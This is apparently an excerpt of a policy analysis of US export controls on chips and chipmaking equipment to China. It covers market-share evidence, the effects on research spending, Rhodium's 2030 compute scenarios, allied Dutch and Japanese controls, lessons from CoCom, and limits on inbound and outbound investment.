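CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of the domestic market for chipmaking equipment rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. They supply 40 percent of the equipment for etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip. The analysts think these gains probably come mostly from equipment for older kinds of chip, and accept that the controls have so far kept China from going much beyond the 7-nanometre generation. In a Shenzhen laboratory, former engineers from the Dutch firm ASML have reportedly used parts from older ASML machines to build a machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used for the most advanced chips, which ASML monopolises. Going from there to reliable mass production would be a big step.

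In a 2025 CSIS study, many American toolmakers reported that their sales to China were still growing because the whole Chinese chip industry was expanding. They also said sales would have grown much faster if Chinese chipmakers had not been replacing American tools.

The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 units of a processor said to be comparable to Nvidia's H20, and at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. These are large numbers for an industry that struggled to find customers a few years earlier. But market share is a poor measure of Chinese progress, because it rises whenever foreign chips leave the market, even if Chinese factories make no more than before.

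Comparisons of quality and volume look worse for China. A speaker at the CFR briefing on the H200 said that it was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to make one as good for two years. A Washington Examiner commentary cited reports that China might triple its output of advanced chips in 2026 and still fall far short of Nvidia's. Huang has described China as "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, disputes this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* and thinks the controls are working. *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating*, a 2025 letter in The Wall Street Journal, points out that the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, called chip controls his company's biggest constraint.

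The CSIS analysts are probably right that the controls sped up the switch to Chinese suppliers, but it is much harder to know by how much. The Chinese government was also spending heavily and issuing orders, including a reported 2024 instruction that telecoms operators remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. CSIS cannot separate these causes the way Liu and colleagues could for the 2007 rule. Some of its evidence is also weaker than it looks. It notes that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 after the controls arrived, but that was in October, too late to explain much of the full-year fall.

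### American sales and research

Friedberg and Boustany conceded in 2019 that controls could harm research. They proposed coordinating controls with friendly countries, restricting machinery before finished products, and spending more public money on research. Joint controls keep foreign rivals from taking the sales American firms lose, but they do not restore those sales. Continuing to sell finished chips would have protected some revenue, but by 2025 Friedberg no longer supported this for advanced AI chips. Public spending would therefore have to make up most of any lost research funding.

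Forecasts of the damage have varied widely. The consultancy BCG (2020) predicted that a complete ban on sales to China would cut US chip companies' revenue by 37 percent and their research spending by 30 to 60 percent. More recently, ITIF estimated a smaller research loss from a complete break, about $14 billion out of $56 billion a year, by multiplying the lost revenue by the 17.7 percent of sales that the industry spends on research. ITIF says this scenario goes well beyond the actual controls. Research spending would fall by about $3 billion if US firms lost a quarter of their Chinese sales, and by about $1 billion if they lost a tenth.

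ITIF's model also divides the lost sales among other countries' firms according to their existing market shares. Chinese companies get only $9 billion of the $77 billion, and South Korean companies get $21 billion. The model doesn't account for Chinese buyers deliberately turning to Chinese suppliers, so it is of little use for judging whether controls speed up self-reliance.

Leading chip companies' research spending has gone up so far. Andreas Schumacher's CSIS paper *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 of these companies and sorted them by what they had told investors about the controls. In the two years after October 2022, affected companies spent 68 percent more on research than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27 percent more. Schumacher warns that the controls hit companies selling AI chips and related equipment just as demand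 for AI took off. The comparison therefore mostly reflects the boom, and Nvidia might have spent even more with full access to China. But the data, which end in 2024, are hard to reconcile with the fear that controls would make research shrink.

Companies that benefit less from AI may have a harder time. Schumacher also describes a New York Federal Reserve analysis of American export controls across all industries since 1997, which linked them to lower share prices, bank lending, profits and employment. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* adds that, according to the New York Fed, affected American firms had not found new partners in allied countries. The Asia Society expects the 2022 controls to "cripple" American makers of chipmaking equipment, which looks exaggerated while their sales to China are still growing. But the worry is relevant to Friedberg because he and Boustany wanted to restrict machinery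 before chips.

A government could afford to replace $14 billion of research a year. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing, research and training. In March 2026, however, CSIS reported that most of the research funding was on hold, so the US government was neglecting to replace the research even though it had adopted the restrictions.

### The choice in December 2026

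Charles Wessner, one of the three CSIS analysts, has become a prominent critic of relying on controls, though he does not want to abolish them. In April, he testified to a House subcommittee that controls are an important tool but may in some cases speed up the development of foreign substitutes (Wessner 2026). *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report from September (Wessner 2026), concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment. This view is close to Boustany and Friedberg's in 2019.

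Rhodium Group offers the most useful numbers for deciding whether to tighten or loosen controls. It estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. In the looser scenario, the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. In the tighter one, it enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the estimated American advantage in 2030.

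| | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If the critics are completely right that tighter controls make Chinese output grow quickly and looser controls keep it slow, the American advantage is fivefold either way. If policy affects Chinese output less than that, tighter controls leave the United States further ahead than looser ones would. On these estimates, fear of speeding up Chinese industry is not a sufficient reason to loosen the controls before 2030.

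The estimates stop in 2030, though. As the invented example shows, this matters because China would be better placed for the following decade if it reached a given level of computing power with its own fast-growing factories than if it rented much of that power. The tighter scenario also assumes effective enforcement. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled mix of the two scenarios, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation.

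Renting computing to Chinese companies improves the case for keeping China dependent, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer, whereas a chip keeps working after Nvidia has shipped it. Friedberg's 2025 reply was about selling chips and did not consider renting. Still, he would probably expect Chinese companies to rent American computing while their government kept building a domestic supply, and to leave once they could. Rhodium Group also expects the Chinese government to keep pursuing self-reliance if American policy remains muddled.

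## Allies and investors: who else must take part

An export control hurts China only if Chinese buyers cannot get the same thing elsewhere. If an American toolmaker refuses an order and a Japanese firm fills it with an equivalent machine, the American firm loses the sale to the Japanese one and the Chinese factory still opens on schedule. This problem is called foreign availability. The buyer loses only the difference between the refused product and the best substitute still on sale, so withholding a much better machine can do some damage even when rivals exist, while withholding an ordinary one does almost none.

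Boustany and Friedberg thought the worst drawback of badly designed controls was that Chinese companies unable to buy, extort or steal a technology from one firm would try others until they succeeded. They therefore advised starting with technologies in which only a few friendly countries lead, such as chipmaking equipment and perhaps aerospace. Controls work better when more of the suppliers join, and getting all of them to join is easier when there are few.

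The partners would not have to agree with Washington about China's strategic ambitions, since some were already guarding their technology to protect their own companies. That makes the advice more realistic than a plan that requires such agreement, but a government that joins for this reason may leave if taking part hurts its companies.

In April 2023, as a commissioner at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Friedberg asked Cordell Hull, who had run the Bureau of Industry and Security under Trump, where the United States could act alone. Hull cited the earlier action against Huawei. Officials had concluded that they did not need anyone's help because American firms held, as he remembered it, more than 90 percent of the relevant equipment market. The United States did need help with the October 2022 controls, because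 Dutch and Japanese firms also had large market shares.

Friedberg then asked whether a group of countries might organize itself around a fixed core, perhaps the G7, or as "a kind of pickup team", with different members for each technology, as in semiconductors. Hull doubted that a new body working by consensus would succeed and thought two, three or four countries could often do a great deal. Martijn Rasser, a former Center for a New American Security researcher, preferred a broader alliance that would also invest jointly in research and factories, so that members got something in return for lost sales. Friedberg did not say which he favoured, and the 2019 report had left both possibilities open.

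### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The United States announced its controls in October 2022, before its partners had agreed to match them. It reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023. Japan's rules took effect that July and require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning, etching and coating wafers. The Dutch rules followed in September and cover some coating equipment and ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines use an older technique than ASML's extreme ultraviolet ones, which the Dutch government had already kept out of China since 2019, but they can still make fairly advanced chips if the manufacturer repeats the patterning step. The Dutch government later extended its rules to older deep ultraviolet models and some measuring and inspection equipment.

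The Dutch joined partly under pressure. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) quote a former Biden official who said that the Netherlands agreed only "under significant duress". The United States claims authority over many foreign products that contain American technology, and in October 2023 it lowered the minimum American content required for that authority to zero for advanced lithography equipment. Biden's officials also told allies that the United States might use the most severe trade restrictions available if ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology.

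The controls still have several gaps.

Chinese firms could keep ordering from Dutch and Japanese suppliers for months after the American announcement, and they stockpiled large numbers of deep ultraviolet machines. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has used such machines to produce 7-nanometre processors for Huawei. A joint announcement would have prevented much of this, but it would also have let any one government delay the others, so Washington had a reason to go first.

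Machines also need servicing after the sale. If ASML's engineers stopped maintaining the machines already in China, that stockpile would gradually become less useful, unlike a stockpile of chips. The Biden administration asked for servicing to stop, and the second Trump administration raised the issue with both governments, but stopping would break ASML's contracts with its customers.

The partners' laws also differ from the American ones. Japan avoids naming China as a target and resisted extending the controls to chemicals, which its firms export in large quantities. South Korean companies have cut sales of advanced chips to comply with American rules, but Lind and Mastanduno report that Seoul has passed no such controls of its own. The United States claims the power to control its technology as it passes through third countries, but none of the partners does. Washington is therefore left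 to police much of the system, including the parts that other governments nominally run.

### How Washington treats its partners

Friedberg said in September 2025, on Conversations with Bill Kristol, that the United States had put a lot of pressure on its allies over chip controls and that most had gone along. He did not object to the pressure, but in their 2019 report he and Boustany warned against using threats and "public hectoring" to get allies to exclude Huawei, because elected leaders may feel obliged to refuse. They also noticed a suspicion in some European capitals that American security warnings were a way to help American companies. Private pressure is less likely than public threats to provoke a refusal, but the Dutch case suggests that the kind of cooperation Friedberg prefers needed more coercion than he and Boustany had hoped.

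In 2025 Friedberg was worried about American conduct on other matters. US immigration agents had just detained several hundred workers at a Hyundai site in Georgia, even though the South Korean company was building factories in the United States as Washington had asked. The Pentagon was reviewing a promise to sell nuclear-powered submarines to Australia and ending a small aid programme for European countries near Russia, and the administration was fighting with Japan over trade. Friedberg argued that because these allies are democracies, each episode weakens the people there who favour staying close to the United States.

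Friedberg was more confident about the Asian alliances than the European ones. He thought Japan had worked out long ago that it could not get an acceptable deal from China. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he had met European parliamentarians whose language about China reminded him of the Cold War, but he was no longer sure this mood would last. Still, he saw little sign of Europeans turning to China, which wants to sell them manufactured goods and has little to offer in return.

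By May 2026 he was more pessimistic. On Conversations with Bill Kristol he said that Trump's tariffs and "bullying demeanor" had given China openings to divide the Europeans from the United States, and that the war with Iran had antagonized allies further. He still thought China had gained less than it hoped, because European governments had recognized the danger to their manufacturers. He has also warned that allies would be less willing to join export controls if Washington seemed to be backing away from them. This is especially plausible for the Netherlands, because ASML's lost sales are hard to justify to Dutch voters while the US government licenses Nvidia to sell to China.

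In the two interviews, Friedberg does not name any ally that has loosened a control. His evidence is mostly about mood and trust, so it supports a prediction that the next request to allies will be harder, but it does not show that existing cooperation has broken down.

Friedberg thinks trade could bring Europe and the United States closer again. In *Stopping the Next China Shock*, a 2024 article in Foreign Affairs, he proposed a trade defense coalition, a group of countries that would act together against floods of subsidised Chinese goods. Export controls keep from China something it lacks, so one country that sells the missing machine can defeat them. Import restrictions deprive Chinese factories of customers, and a country that stays out cannot undo them so easily. It is also likely to receive more of the diverted goods, which gives it a reason to join. The costs of import restrictions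 fall on consumers and firms that would have bought the cheap imports, while those of export controls fall on companies that would have sold technology. European governments that want protection from Chinese electric cars will therefore not necessarily agree to stop selling China lithography machines.

### The CoCom precedent

During the Cold War, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which lasted from 1949 until 1994. Members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned technology. CoCom had no treaty because several governments did not want to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is much looser. Russia belongs to it, and each member decides for itself what to sell.

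Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom, all discouraging:

1. Controls that begin small tend to grow, which makes them harder to enforce and gives partners more reason to defect.
2. The target gets hold of much of the technology anyway.
3. Enforcement causes quarrels among the allies.

Friedberg's advice to start small looks like a direct response to the first lesson, but he doesn't explain how to keep controls small. CoCom's controls grew partly because officials could not separate the Soviet economy from the Soviet military, and partly because American politicians feared looking weak. They also grew when Washington began to care more about manufacturing know-how than about finished products. A 1976 Pentagon report made the case for this change, and the Defense Department then drew up a list covering 15 broad fields of technology. Boustany and Friedberg recommended much the same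 change of emphasis in 2019 as a way to limit the harm from controls. That can work for a single narrow industry, such as lithography, but controls on know-how in computing or biotechnology in general could cover almost anything. Boustany and Friedberg also reject obvious military use as the boundary for controls, so the rest of their argument works against the advice to start small.

Starting with a small group of countries limits leakage better. CoCom had 17 members by the end, and in the 1970s they were requesting thousands of exceptions a year. In the best-known violation, Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped make its submarines quieter. Toshiba refused at first, but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. With three supplier countries, there are fewer firms to watch and fewer competitors' sales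 to use as an excuse. The largest lithography machines are also much harder to smuggle than chips, which people have carried in small packages. But a small group cannot do much about theft or about engineers who change employers, and Huawei has recruited many people from ASML and its American competitors.

Lind and Mastanduno focus mainly on how a rival uses technology that leaks. The Soviet Union stole or bought a great deal of Western technology but failed to make good use of it, because factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to innovate. Chinese companies face competition and are good at absorbing foreign technology. A leak therefore helps China more than it helped the Soviet Union, whichever partners take part in the controls.

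The advice fits the third lesson best. CoCom's worst crisis came after Poland declared martial law in 1981, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Washington, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their firms to ignore the American order. A narrow control on products that the partners themselves want to protect is less likely to cause such a quarrel. Lind and Mastanduno also oppose a formal new CoCom because it would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides openly. Their objection is an argument for Friedberg's pickup team.

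Even so, the conditions for allied cooperation are worse now than during the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also use its control of critical minerals to retaliate. And it does not pose the kind of direct military threat to the Netherlands that the Soviet army posed to Western Europe.

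Still, Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that CoCom probably delayed Soviet military progress. In 1978 a Pentagon official estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The official ran the control effort, so the estimate may be generous, and the Soviet Union remained dangerous throughout. But Boustany and Friedberg asked only for a margin of advantage, and a few years' delay would meet that standard, though it would disappoint anyone who wants as large a lead as possible.

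### Money going in and out

The tight limits that Boustany and Friedberg wanted on Chinese investment would work through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases. The committee can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block it. A 2018 law, which Boustany and Friedberg welcomed, let the committee review some minority stakes in companies that handle critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. They were particularly worried about data on American citizens, including health and genetic records. They also wanted the United States to share information with allied screening agencies and coordinate formally with the European Union, since a Chinese investor turned away in California may find a similar company in Germany.

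Two witnesses at the 2023 hearing, Hull and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, separately identified a weakness in the system. It uses the export-control lists to define critical technology, and those lists require precise technical specifications. A young company may have valuable skills long before officials can write one. This supports Friedberg's view that nobody can reliably sort new technologies early on.

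Outbound investment limits are harder to justify by the logic of choke points, because money is about the easiest input to replace. Kilcrease warned in testimony to the Commission that if the United States acted alone, European and Asian investors would step in. The stronger case for limits is that an experienced venture investor, besides providing money, may help a start-up recruit, manage its growth and find customers. When the Commission's chair asked how much American investment in China was of this kind, Kilcrease said that nobody knew, which was one reason she wanted investors to notify the government of their deals. She also wanted narrow rules. Direct American investment in China stood at $118 billion, out of $6.5 trillion worldwide, and much of it posed no danger. By one estimate, some of the proposals then under discussion would have covered 43 percent of American investment flows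 to China.

The US government has since adopted fairly narrow rules on outbound investment. President Biden ordered them in August 2023, and they took effect in January 2025. They forbid Americans to make certain investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI, and require Americans to notify the Treasury of certain other investments in such companies. Investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is legal, because the Treasury doesn't approve deals one by one the way the committee on inbound investment does. In December 2025 Congress wrote limits on outbound investment into law, added hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the technologies covered, and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to issue new regulations.

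The Commission has asked for more. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, said at the 2023 hearing that it had already recommended restricting American capital flows to China in sensitive technologies. In its 2024 annual report, published while Friedberg was a member, the Commission called for a dedicated outbound investment office and for aligning the restricted sectors with export controls. These collective recommendations are weak evidence of what any one commissioner thinks.

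Friedberg has said little about limits on outbound investment. The 2019 report left out American portfolio investment in China, meaning purchases of shares and bonds that bring no say in running a company. Kilcrease was at the 2023 session on policy tools to discuss outbound limits, but Friedberg used his time to ask about export controls. He did not raise outbound limits in the September 2025 or May 2026 interviews either. His general argument seems to favour them, since American capital and expertise can strengthen Chinese technology companies just as American machines can. But it does not settle how far the limits should go, and the current rules largely exempt publicly traded shares, which are a large part of the portfolio investment he left for later.
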